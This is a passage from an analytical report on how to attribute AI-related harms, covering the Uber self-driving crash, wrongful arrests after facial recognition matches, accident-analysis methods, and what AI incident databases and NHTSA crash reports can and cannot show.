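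The evidence against Uber's organisational choices is strongest for its decision to switch off Volvo's system. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track, where an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. The two systems could then run together, so Uber could have had this protection without improving its own model.

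The evidence about the second operator is weaker. With a colleague beside her, the operator would probably not have watched a television show. But the colleague's main job was to record events on a laptop, so they might not have seen the woman either. Uber's recordings could have helped, because an investigator could compare how often drivers looked away when alone and when with a colleague.

It is even harder to show that the missing safety plan caused the crash. A plan prevents accidents only by changing other decisions, so an investigator would have to show which decision the plan would have changed.

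### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police use facial recognition to search collections of photos, such as mugshots, for people who resemble a suspect. The software returns possible matches, and the police decide what other evidence they need before an arrest.

Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, name 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches between 2019 and 2025. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several people suing over such arrests. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) raises the number to 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine as of March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that a search led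 to their arrest.

More than one supplier seems to be involved. Detroit, where police made three of the 14 arrests, bought its software from DataWorks Plus in 2017, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. The AI Incident Database names Clearview AI among the alleged suppliers in a group of cases from several states. The police didn't always run the search themselves. In Reno, Nevada, the match came from a casino, and *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* (Burt, 2026) describes the resulting lawsuit. Without knowing which version produced each match, or how many searches each product performed, nobody can tell whether some products lead to more wrongful arrests than others.

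Police often had evidence against the match, or could easily have found it. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police investigating Nijeer Parks didn't wait for the results of DNA and fingerprint tests, which would have pointed to someone else. Robert Dillon lived five hours from the scene of the crime, and a search of licence-plate records found no sign of his car nearby, according to the ACLU of Florida.

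Police often did look for confirmation, but the match influenced what they found. In at least seven cases they put the matched person's photograph in a line-up, and the witness picked it. This is weak confirmation, because the software had chosen that person for looking like the suspect, and the other people in the line-up usually looked less like the suspect. In other cases, an officer only compared the matched person's photograph with the suspect's.

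A written rule against relying on matches doesn't always prevent this. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his lawsuit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over a 2024 arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his allegation that the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing. If the allegations are true, the department had the right rule, and the fault lies with the detective, whoever should have enforced the rule, or both.

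### What better algorithms can change

Facial recognition improved greatly before and during these years. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best algorithm in 2018 failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% for the best in 2014. Yet Yu and Wessler's list includes one to three arrests for each year from 2019 to 2025. The number of such arrests per search may still have fallen, since police may have made many more searches.

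But those NIST figures describe searches in which the right person was in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches with software that always returns a list of the closest faces, and the culprit is in the database for 600 of those searches. An algorithm that misses 4% of these culprits returns only innocent people in 24 of the 600 searches, and one that misses 0.2% does so in about one. In the other 400 searches, both algorithms return only innocent people. The better algorithm therefore reduces the number of searches that return only innocent people from 424 to about 401, and the innocent people it returns may look more like the culprit.

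A better algorithm could help more if the police set it to return nobody when no face is similar enough. A better algorithm could also be fairer. Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match are Black, and NIST found that many algorithms produced more false matches for some racial groups than for others. The best algorithms now show very small differences, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The software can therefore contribute to a wrongful arrest even when the police should have caught its mistake.

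### Detroit's change of policy

Detroit's 2019 policy already barred police from arresting anyone on the basis of a match alone, and required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it. Police arrested Woodruff more than three years later. Biometric Update's *Michigan to adopt strongest laws in the US on police use* reports that the department amended the policy after her arrest.

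The 2019 rule did not specify what counted as additional evidence. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over a shop theft, after a false match led to an employee picking him from a set of six photographs. The employee had seen the surveillance video but had not been present at the theft.

Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Under the settlement, described in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, police cannot arrest someone based only on a match, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They also need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before holding such a line-up. A court can enforce the agreement for four years. The department added these rules to its policy in August 2024.

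Searches then became rare. The department made 115 requests in 2020 and about 100 in 2023, but only 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, one of which produced a lead. It attributes the fall to the new rules. However, it says it has not paid for facial recognition since 2022, and it can now request searches from the Michigan State Police, so the software may have changed as well as the practice.

Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's in February 2023, but the first 18 months of that period came before the new policy. There have also been too few searches since the policy took effect to show whether police now handle matches more carefully. If the department ran about 100 searches a year from 2018 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests work out to one per 200 searches. At that rate, nine searches would produce no wrongful arrest about 96% of the time. The policy may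 well have prevented wrongful arrests by discouraging searches, but there is little evidence yet about how safe each remaining search is.

The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no searches in breach of policy from January to 28 December 2025. These are the department's own figures, and they cover searches, not arrests. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition leads to an arrest. The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The department has completed the audit but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

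Michigan could provide a better test, because the state police run searches for many local departments. Researchers could compare departments that use the same service but have different rules about evidence. Wrongful arrests are too rare to give a quick answer, so researchers could instead count warrant requests that lack independent evidence.

### Accidents as failures of control

The engineer Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on separately written programs with Knight, developed a way of analysing accidents without assigning each one to a single category. She described the method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), most fully in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. In STAMP, an accident happens because a system failed to enforce limits that would have kept it safe, such as "the car must not hit a pedestrian". This can happen even if every part works as its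 designers intended.

Each level of the system controls the one below it, which requires a way to act, information about what is happening, and an accurate picture of what it controls. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for applying this model to an accident. The investigator identifies the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it, then maps who or what was responsible for enforcing each limit. The investigator asks why each responsible party's actions seemed reasonable at the time and what information it lacked. Finally, the investigator looks for problems that affected several levels, such as poor communication, and recommends changes.

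In Tempe, control failed at several levels:

- Uber's software controlled the car, but its picture of the road was wrong because it kept treating the woman as a new object.
- The operator supervised the software, but she wasn't watching the road, and the software gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.
- Uber's managers supervised the operators, but rarely watched the recordings that would have shown them using phones.
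- Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing cars with a person inside. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them.

CAST's question about why each decision seemed reasonable helps explain Uber's choices. Uber turned off Volvo's braking to avoid interference, delayed its own braking to avoid false alarms, and removed the second operator because the tablet had made recording easier. Together, these decisions left one person as the main protection against software mistakes. People are poor at watching automation that usually works, as the NTSB also found in its investigations of Tesla and Ford drivers.

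An analyst using STAMP also looks for information that gets lost between levels. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. Someone on an email list for police and private investigators had run the suspect's picture through facial recognition and sent back her name. A bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition software, but told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler say that police then concealed their reliance on the software from the court. The Kentucky judge likewise saw good reason to believe that the court would have refused a warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Judges are supposed to stop weak cases, but they can't if they don't know where the identification came from.

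### Can an organisation always be blamed?

Critics can object that this kind of analysis will always find an organisational cause. Almost every faulty component is in use because someone chose it, tested it too little or failed to limit its use. An investigator can blame a company for having no rule against a dangerous practice, for poor enforcement if it had a rule, or for a poor safety culture if it enforced the rule. An explanation that fits every accident cannot be refuted. This kind of analysis can also excuse a bad product, because a supplier of facial recognition could respond to every false match by saying that the police should have checked it.

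Leveson answers that CAST looks for changes that would have prevented the accident, not for someone to blame, and that these changes can include better components. When an organisation is at fault, its equipment may be too. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber changed its software as well as its staffing and management.

Evidence can also refute claims about particular decisions. If Uber's recordings had shown that drivers looked at their phones just as often with a colleague beside them, the case against using a single operator would be much weaker. The NTSB's broader conclusion about safety culture is harder to test, because an investigator would have to break it down into decisions, such as not watching the recordings, and find evidence about each one.

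The same approach can show that a component is at fault. Suppose several police departments require independent evidence before an arrest, enforce the rule equally well, and run similar kinds of searches. If those using one company's software still arrest far more innocent people per search than those using another's, the difference is good evidence against the first product. The police may still have made mistakes, but changing the software would prevent some of the arrests.

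## What incident databases can and cannot show

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases such as wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, but they almost never include the number of searches. A researcher needs both counts to compare two products by wrongful arrests per search. The databases can show that several companies' products fail in the same way, but usually not whether a failure became rarer after a company changed its model.

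### Three ways to collect cases

The AI Incident Database collects articles and other public reports of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a case, and the website encourages people to do so even if they doubt that it qualifies. Computer scientists and philosophers have not agreed on what AI is, so the editors accept or reject cases under a growing set of rules. A typical record gives the date, the reported developer and deployer, the people affected and links to the reports, but has no field for the model's version.

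Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that editors added 148 incidents to the database between May and July 2026. He warns that the batch does not measure how often harms occurred. He searched Kosovo's local news for older incidents that foreign media had missed, so the batch contains many cases from there. It also contains the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, which the database dates to June 2021, about five years before it was added. The number of new entries can therefore rise because an editor searched more thoroughly, even if AI systems fail no more often.

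The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates the search for AI incidents with software that it says scans 150,000 news sources. In early 2025, its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described how two language models sorted the news. A small model discarded events that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one divided the rest into incidents, where AI had caused harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.

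The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) had about 17,048 entries by September 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But in some of them, no AI system had failed. One is about a bank's chief executive warning of job cuts, and another is about the US Air Force's plans for combat drones. A third entry combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with a copyright lawsuit against the company. The entries have labels for country, industry, type of harm and the system's task, but not for the model's version.

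Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that happen while driving automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and many that caused only property damage.

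NHTSA's crash report form asks for the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and a description of the crash. Finding out whether a failure persisted after a software change would require all three, but they are the only answers a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped. The OECD's entry on fatal Tesla crashes from the same week nevertheless includes an AI-written explanation that a malfunction or failure of the system "is implicated".

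| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | NHTSA crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, subject to editors' approval | Software that scans the news | Companies subject to the order |
| What counts | Events that fit the editors' rules | News of actual or plausible harm | Crashes that meet the order's criteria |
| Supplier | If the reports name it | If the news names it | Yes |
| Version | No set field | No set field | Yes, but may be confidential |
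| Operating conditions | In the description, if known | In the description, if known | Road details are public, but design domain may be confidential |
| Opportunities to fail | No | No | No |

### Recording a likely cause

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed a way to add technical causes to the AI Incident Database. Its taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures, records what a system was for, how it worked and what probably went wrong. Annotators mark each label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is less certain but still likely, and link it to the passages that support it.

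The annotator starts with the goal, which news reports usually make clear, and looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. They use those incidents and expert knowledge to infer which methods the new system probably used. They then look at the causes recorded for similar systems and choose the most likely ones for the new incident.

Pittaras and McGregor use incident 72 as an example. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours.

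The system's goal, translation, is known. News reports say that Facebook's translations relied entirely on AI, but they don't say which model produced this one, so an annotator would have to infer the method from other translation systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 72* includes a comment that the man's dialect was "presumably" too rare in the training data. This guess is reasonable, since one report says the number of Arabic dialects makes translation difficult, but nobody appears to have tested it, for example by giving the post to a similar model trained on more of that dialect. The comment is also listed under the system's goal, and the record has no separate entry for the method or the cause of failure.

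The police also acted on a machine translation, which is a fault in how they used the software. Goals, Methods and Failures covers only technical causes, so a count based on it would leave this fault out. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

Two other classifications of the same incident appear to disagree. Under one, the incident is a specification problem, meaning the system did not do what its designers or operators intended. Under the other, which software assigned, it is a lack of capability or robustness. Both are defensible, but a researcher counting causes would get different totals depending on which one they used.

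In their first trial, Pittaras and McGregor labelled 41 incidents, assigning each an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes. They marked 49% of the labels as known. Even if every goal was known, only about 39% of the methods and causes were. The labels also depend on each other, because annotators use the causes recorded for old incidents to choose causes for new ones. If early annotators blame training data for most translation errors, later annotators are more likely to do the same, and the growing count may look like independent confirmation.

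If a later event has the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as an existing incident, the database's editors can list it as a variant of that incident instead of giving it a new number. A failure that recurs after a model update might therefore leave the number of incidents unchanged.

### How well coders agree

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of this method, in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. The second figure is especially uncertain because it comes from only ten pairs of ratings.

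The two reviewers then settled their differences, and several language models matched the agreed answers on severity at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. That suggests software could classify some reports in place of people. But the people and the models read the same incomplete reports, so they could agree on what a report implied and still be wrong about what happened.

The MIT team also tested causes, but only in broad categories: whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. These categories can't separate a faulty model from a faulty harness or objective. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have coded technical causes across a large number of public incidents and published both the coders' agreement and the share of incidents with each cause. Cemri and colleagues' annotators agreed much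 more closely about failures in teams of agents, but they had full records of what the agents did.

The tracker's team may soon replace the model it uses to classify incidents, since Claude Opus 4.6 did better overall than Claude Sonnet 4, the model it was using. If the team used the new model only for new incidents, an apparent change in the kinds of harm might come from the change of classifier. The team plans to avoid this by reclassifying the whole database.

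### Why crash reports differ between manufacturers

NHTSA's crash reports are useful for finding cases to investigate. NHTSA says it learned of 510 of the 956 crashes in its Autopilot review through these reports. Investigators could then ask Tesla for video and data logs, which often contained far more information than the original report.

The reports are much less useful for comparing manufacturers. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial driving automation, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. No other carmaker reported more than 99, and nine reported fewer than ten.

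These differences partly reflect how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send it data remotely, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Judging from the NTSB's figures, only about a quarter of other companies' reports came from remote data. Ford learned of one of its two fatal BlueCruise crashes from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the other when the NTSB contacted the company about a month after the crash. Ford's cars sent the company some driving data, but not whether an airbag had deployed. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably doesn't show the full extent of these crashes.

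Tesla misses some crashes too. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives crash data only when an airbag or similar safety device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes. Tesla's count is therefore too low, but other companies' may be too low by a larger factor.

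Reporting also may not explain the whole difference. More than half of the 2023 cars from nine other major manufacturers were capable of partial automation, but Tesla drivers may use it for more miles. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against comparing companies, partly because they do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel.

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require that new cars with partial automation notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. This would make the records more complete, but the counts would no longer be comparable with those from earlier years, because a carmaker that learned of more crashes could report more even if its cars had become safer.

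A change in reporting rules can hide a real change in the crash rate. Until June 2025, companies had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle needed towing, even if the crash met no other reporting criterion. If 30 of a company's 100 reports in a typical year were for such crashes, dropping this requirement would reduce its count to 70. New software that made crashes 40% more common would then bring the count back to about 100, and the company's record would appear unchanged.

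Crash rates can be compared with better data. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash avoidance features. After adjusting for other differences, such as headlight quality, the study found that partial automation did not lower crash rates. A similar comparison between software versions would require data on which cars had which version and how far they drove with it on.

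### Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers who use language models sometimes cite nonexistent cases or quotations in court filings. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about such filings, and the AI Incident Database also includes some of them. At least nine of the incidents in Atherton's batch involve AI-related errors in court filings or rulings. Product names appear in three of the nine incidents' titles: ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Console and Westlaw CoCounsel, a legal research tool.

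These cases show that products from more than one supplier have produced invented citations. They fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary grading encourages models to guess, but they don't confirm it. An invented citation reaches a judge only if the model produces it and the lawyer fails to check it, so the better way to prevent the next one could be to improve either the model or the law firm's checking. Readers also can't tell from a product's name which version of a model it was running, or whether it had searched a legal database first.

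Incident counts don't show which AI product is safest. In a Cybernews analysis reported by TechRound, most incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025 named no specific tool, but ChatGPT appeared in 35, while Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. These counts cover every kind of incident, and without data on how much people used each product, they can't show whether ChatGPT fails more often or just has more users.

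For the same reason, a rising number of court cases does not show that newer models invent as many citations as older ones. In this invented example, a new model is half as likely as the old one to put a false citation in a filing:

| | Old model, first year | New model, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 1,000 | 2,000 |
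| Share of those that courts notice | 20% | 40% |
| Cases in the database | 200 | 800 |

The database grows four times as fast in the second year because lawyers use AI more and courts have learned to look for its mistakes. The real number of bad filings has doubled, which matters to the courts, even though the model has improved. Publicity can also reduce a count later, if reporters stop covering mistakes that no longer seem unusual.

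Shares of news coverage, like totals, cannot show whether AI models have improved. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD's data to track how much of the coverage goes to each of 14 themes. These shares measure media attention, so the share for privacy incidents could fall just because journalists wrote more about deepfakes. A researcher could test for improvement by giving old and new models the same legal questions and checking every citation.

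### What a useful record would contain

A database could test whether a failure survived a model swap if its entries recorded at least:

- what happened, in enough detail to tell whether it was the same kind of failure as before
- the product, the model's supplier and version, and the version of the software around it
- the conditions at the time, and whether the designers meant the system to work in them
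- what any person supervising the system or checking its output did
- how the case came to light, and which rule required someone to report it.

For each version, even one that never failed, the database would also need to record when the version was in use, what else changed during that time, and how many opportunities it had to fail in each set of conditions. Without the number of opportunities, equal failure counts for two versions would not show whether the failure rate had changed.

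Saving the inputs as well would let investigators run the old and new models on the same cases. These cases need to include a random sample of the old model's successes, so that investigators can also find failures that only the new model produces. If they test only the old model's failures, a new model that fails just as often but on different cases will look like an improvement, because it will get many of the old failures right.

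Companies might object to the cost and to revealing commercial information. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the agency would leave the order's requirements unchanged, partly because many of the proposed changes would have required more work from companies or a costly redesign. NHTSA described the order as an early-warning system and estimated that companies already spend 19,208 hours a year complying with it. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to propose changes.

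The NTSB recommended in 2017 that manufacturers report the miles driven with automation on, and in 2020 it classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Reporting mileage might add little work for some companies. Tesla already collects mileage from its cars remotely, and NHTSA has requested monthly figures in its investigation of Full Self-Driving. Companies that don't collect data remotely would find reporting harder. NHTSA could protect trade secrets by replacing the names of software versions with codes, which would still let outsiders compare crashes before and after an update.
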